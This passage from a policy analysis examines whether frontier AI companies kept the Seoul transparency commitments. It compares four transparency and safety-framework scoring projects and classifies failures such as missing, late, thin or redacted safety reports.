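### Problems that better wording would not solve

All three newer texts let companies publish summaries of at least some of their risk assessments, and a company does not have to mark or explain each omission from a summary. It could comply with every redaction rule by leaving a sensitive result out of the first draft. A fixed list of required contents would help more than a stricter redaction clause. If every report had to state the number of questions in a test, the score and the threshold, outsiders could see that a number was missing even if the company had not marked the omission.

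An outside reviewer also has to judge how much society would benefit from publishing a redacted passage, which takes more than technical expertise. METR is well placed to say whether the passage affects the risk assessment, but it is less clear that an organisation of AI evaluators can say how much a hospital, a school or a rival developer would gain from it. METR measured the benefit mainly by how much publication would improve the public's understanding of risk. That is a sensible measure for a safety report, but the Seoul text refers to "societal benefit" in general. A review panel with a wider membership could consider more kinds of benefit.

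Finally, a company can mark redactions only for information it knows about. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and the same fault had switched off the records that would have revealed it. The filters were off when Anthropic published its February Risk Report, which did not assess these platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk during that period from "very low" to "low". Even a perfect review of the February redactions would have missed the problem, because the report had no passage about it to redact.

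## Measuring how much accountability was lost, and why

Individual cases show that companies sometimes publish too little or too late, but not how often. Four research projects have scored groups of companies against the same criteria. None was designed to measure compliance with paragraph VII, so whether a score is evidence about the Seoul commitments depends on what it covers.

### Scores on the White House commitments

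*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025, breaks eight promises that companies made from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. The researchers looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

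These promises are separate from the Seoul commitments, which six of the 16 companies, including Apple, never signed. The other ten companies' individual scores average 63%, but even that figure includes subjects such as watermarking and public education, which have little to do with severe risks.

The results for individual indicators are more useful. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps advertise the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly shown that they shared non-public information with the government.

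The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The body of the paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company results match the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon each met one, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of good security. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and the researchers accept that security can be a reason not to publish. They also point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Two researchers scored every item separately and at first disagreed on about a quarter of them, partly because the promises were vague.

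### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that Seoul signatories had published. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%). The median was 18%.

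The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies have already done. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, and copying the best provisions would raise it to 75%.

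Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for this gap, because those provisions are already public and a company gives away very little by naming the person who can stop a release.

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework at face value, so a company could score well by making firm promises it then ignored, or badly because its document was vague, even if its practices were good. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the result does not reflect the February 2026 rewrite.

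### Grades for sharing information

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), outside experts graded eight companies from A to F in six areas, including information sharing. The July 2026 edition added Mistral.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− |
| Meta | D− | D+ |
| xAI | C | D |
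| Z.ai (Zhipu) | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | C− | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | D− |

Six of the eight companies graded both times did worse in July, while Google DeepMind and Meta improved. This is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because the grade covers much more than safety reports. Its ten indicators include whether a company has signed the EU code, how it has lobbied on safety laws, and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The experts choose their own weights, and the panel changed between editions.

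One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and Meta did the reverse, which may explain part of xAI's fall and Meta's rise.

Axios pointed out the institute's advocacy, which is another reason to rely more on the index's evidence than on its grades. Mistral's objection that the method penalises open-source work is reasonable where a grade depends on safeguards that customers can add themselves, but less convincing for information sharing. Outsiders can test a model if they can download its weights, but the weights do not show which tests the developer ran or why it approved the release.

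### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on the economy. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

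The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page. Stanford University (2025) gave the same caveat when it reported the results. The sample also changed, with xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek scored for the first time. In 2024 every company submitted a report about itself, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information for six companies themselves.

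Some of the decline occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all fell, by between 2 points for Amazon and 37 for Mistral. New criteria affected all six companies, so the change in criteria does not easily explain why Mistral's score fell so much more than Amazon's.

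The index also helps to assess Mistral's complaint about the other index. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose flagship models were also open, averaged 30. Companies that release their weights can evidently score well or badly on transparency.

IBM's score of 95 shows the risk of using this index to judge the Seoul commitments. IBM was unusually open about how it built its model, but it had published no framework for severe risks. The index covers many things that the Seoul commitments do not, and a company could score well on it while breaking its clearest Seoul promise.

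Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House study, so the two projects are not fully independent. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### What public documents cannot show

All four projects rely mainly on what companies publish, so they cannot reliably distinguish work a company did not do from work it did not disclose. In the White House study, for example, a company with no programme for detecting insider threats would get a zero on that indicator, and so would a company with an excellent programme that it keeps secret.

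The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index acknowledges this problem but still states that no company conducted human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm, on the flagship models it covered. The index would have reported the same finding if a company had run such a trial without disclosing it.

Asking companies directly helps a little, because it can reveal what a model card leaves out. Google told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card summary did not mention them.

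But survey answers have weaknesses too. Google described its framework as fully implemented, while the institute described it on its grading sheet as still being implemented. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey.

The effect on the public is much the same whether a company skipped a test or hid the result, because nobody outside the company can check the risk. The difference matters when deciding what caused the loss of accountability, since the exception can excuse a company only for withholding information it has.

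### Five kinds of failure

Sorting the failures by kind makes it easier to see how many of them the exception could explain.

| Kind of failure | What it means | Example | Could the exception explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | The commitments call for a public document and there is none | Signatories without a framework for severe risks | No |
| Published late | The document appears after its deadline, or after people can use the model | Google's test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Only if the information was temporarily sensitive |
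| Too thin | A document exists, but readers cannot check its conclusions | Google's first card for the same model | Possibly |
| Changed without reasons | The company revises its approach and does not explain why | Anthropic's July 2026 change to who on its staff sees full risk reports | No |
| Withheld under the exception | The company has the information and leaves it out because of risk or commercial harm | The redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, if the harm is disproportionate |

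*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts eight of the twenty signatories in the first group, including all three Chinese companies. Only this kind of failure has a reliable count, because nobody has to report a late or thin document, and any count of those depends on how strict the person counting is.

A single case can involve several failures. For example, xAI's first finished framework was late, and Stelling and colleagues found that it omitted specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, released a month before the final version, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove why xAI removed the thresholds.

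Reports are hardest to classify when they are thin and the company has not said why. It is safest to count information as withheld under the exception only if the company has given risk or commercial harm as its reason. Some reports that now count as thin would move to the last row if companies gave their reasons.

### When companies gave a reason

The four projects score what companies disclosed, not why they left things out, so they cannot show how often companies rely on the exception. Some examples are documented, but they do not provide an overall count.

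Most of the clear cases of a company justifying specific omissions come from Anthropic. In at least four risk reports, from the 2025 pilot to the August 2026 report, it cited misuse, security or commercial harm as reasons for withholding information.

OpenAI said in its 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators need its approval to publish results from tests done before a model's release, "to protect confidential information". That reason is broader than the exception allows, since a company can declare almost anything confidential. OpenAI added that evaluators may publish freely about tests they run independently on the released model.

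The public lost little from redactions in the cases an outsider could check, such as the Opus 4.6 report, which METR reviewed. But Anthropic chose to let METR see the redacted material, and a company with something worse to hide would be less likely to do so. These cases therefore probably make the exception look more harmless than it is.

### The argument that the exception emptied the duty

The exception was an obvious weakness from the start. Computer Weekly described the public transparency commitment as "limited" when the companies announced it. The heading above paragraphs VII and VIII in AGORA's copy also commits companies only to being "appropriately transparent".

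The scores are roughly what one would expect if companies used the exception heavily. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models, much of which is commercially valuable. The White House study found the lowest scores on the security of model weights, where disclosure could increase risk. Companies were much more willing to publish evaluations of their models, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

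However, most of this secrecy is older than the exception. In October 2023, seven months before the Seoul summit, the first transparency index found every company it assessed opaque about its training data and computing costs. Companies outside the Seoul commitments, such as Midjourney and AI21 Labs, keep similar secrets. The exception therefore did not create this secrecy, but it may have let signatories continue it after promising to be more open.

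Some of the undisclosed information was also less sensitive than the companies' silence suggested. When the index team asked companies for reports in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. A company that could publish a figure because academics asked for it would have had trouble arguing a few months earlier that publishing it would cause disproportionate harm.

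### The argument that deadlines and enforcement mattered more

The best evidence for this view is that outsiders can most confidently identify the failures that the exception cannot excuse, such as a missing framework.

A deadline alone was not enough, since those eight signatories still had no suitable framework months after it passed and faced no penalty. The White House study found a similar flaw in the earlier commitments, which nobody had created a way to monitor. It recommended that companies publish a progress report six months after making such promises, listing the actions they had taken on each one.

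Companies seem to respond to legally binding deadlines. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. They may also have done so because their models were becoming more dangerous. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly on subjects such as usage policies, so the difference is weak evidence about safety reporting.

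A regulator could do little to enforce a vague promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. But a regulator could ask to see what a company had withheld and reject a bad excuse, so better enforcement would also limit abuse of the commercial-sensitivity exception.

Overall, the evidence for this explanation is stronger, because outsiders can point to specific missing and late documents, while the case against the commercial-sensitivity exception depends largely on guessing why reports are thin.

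### Whether companies would have disclosed less without the commitments

Accountability was lost only if companies would otherwise have disclosed more, and they might have disclosed less. Nine of the twelve frameworks came after the summit, and most of those apparently existed at least in draft by the February 2025 deadline, eleven months before California's disclosure law took effect. Some companies might have written one anyway, but the timing suggests that the Seoul commitments mattered.

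No study has a proper comparison group, and the available comparisons are tiny. Seven of the nine companies in the July 2026 index had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those seven had published a framework. Neither non-signatory, Alibaba or DeepSeek, had published one.

This pattern is weak evidence that the commitments worked, because it could also reflect where the companies are based. All five with a framework are American, and by then California required large developers to publish one. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and none of them had published a framework. Only Z.ai had signed the commitments, so signing made no visible difference among these three.

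The lower transparency scores of 2025 are inconclusive, because they cover many subjects outside the Seoul text and the criteria had changed. The White House study called for companies to state what they had changed because of their commitments. Such statements would be better evidence than any of these scores. For now, it is reasonable to credit the Seoul commitments with some of the new frameworks. There is much less reason to think that they improved what companies report about each model, since several were already publishing model cards before the summit.
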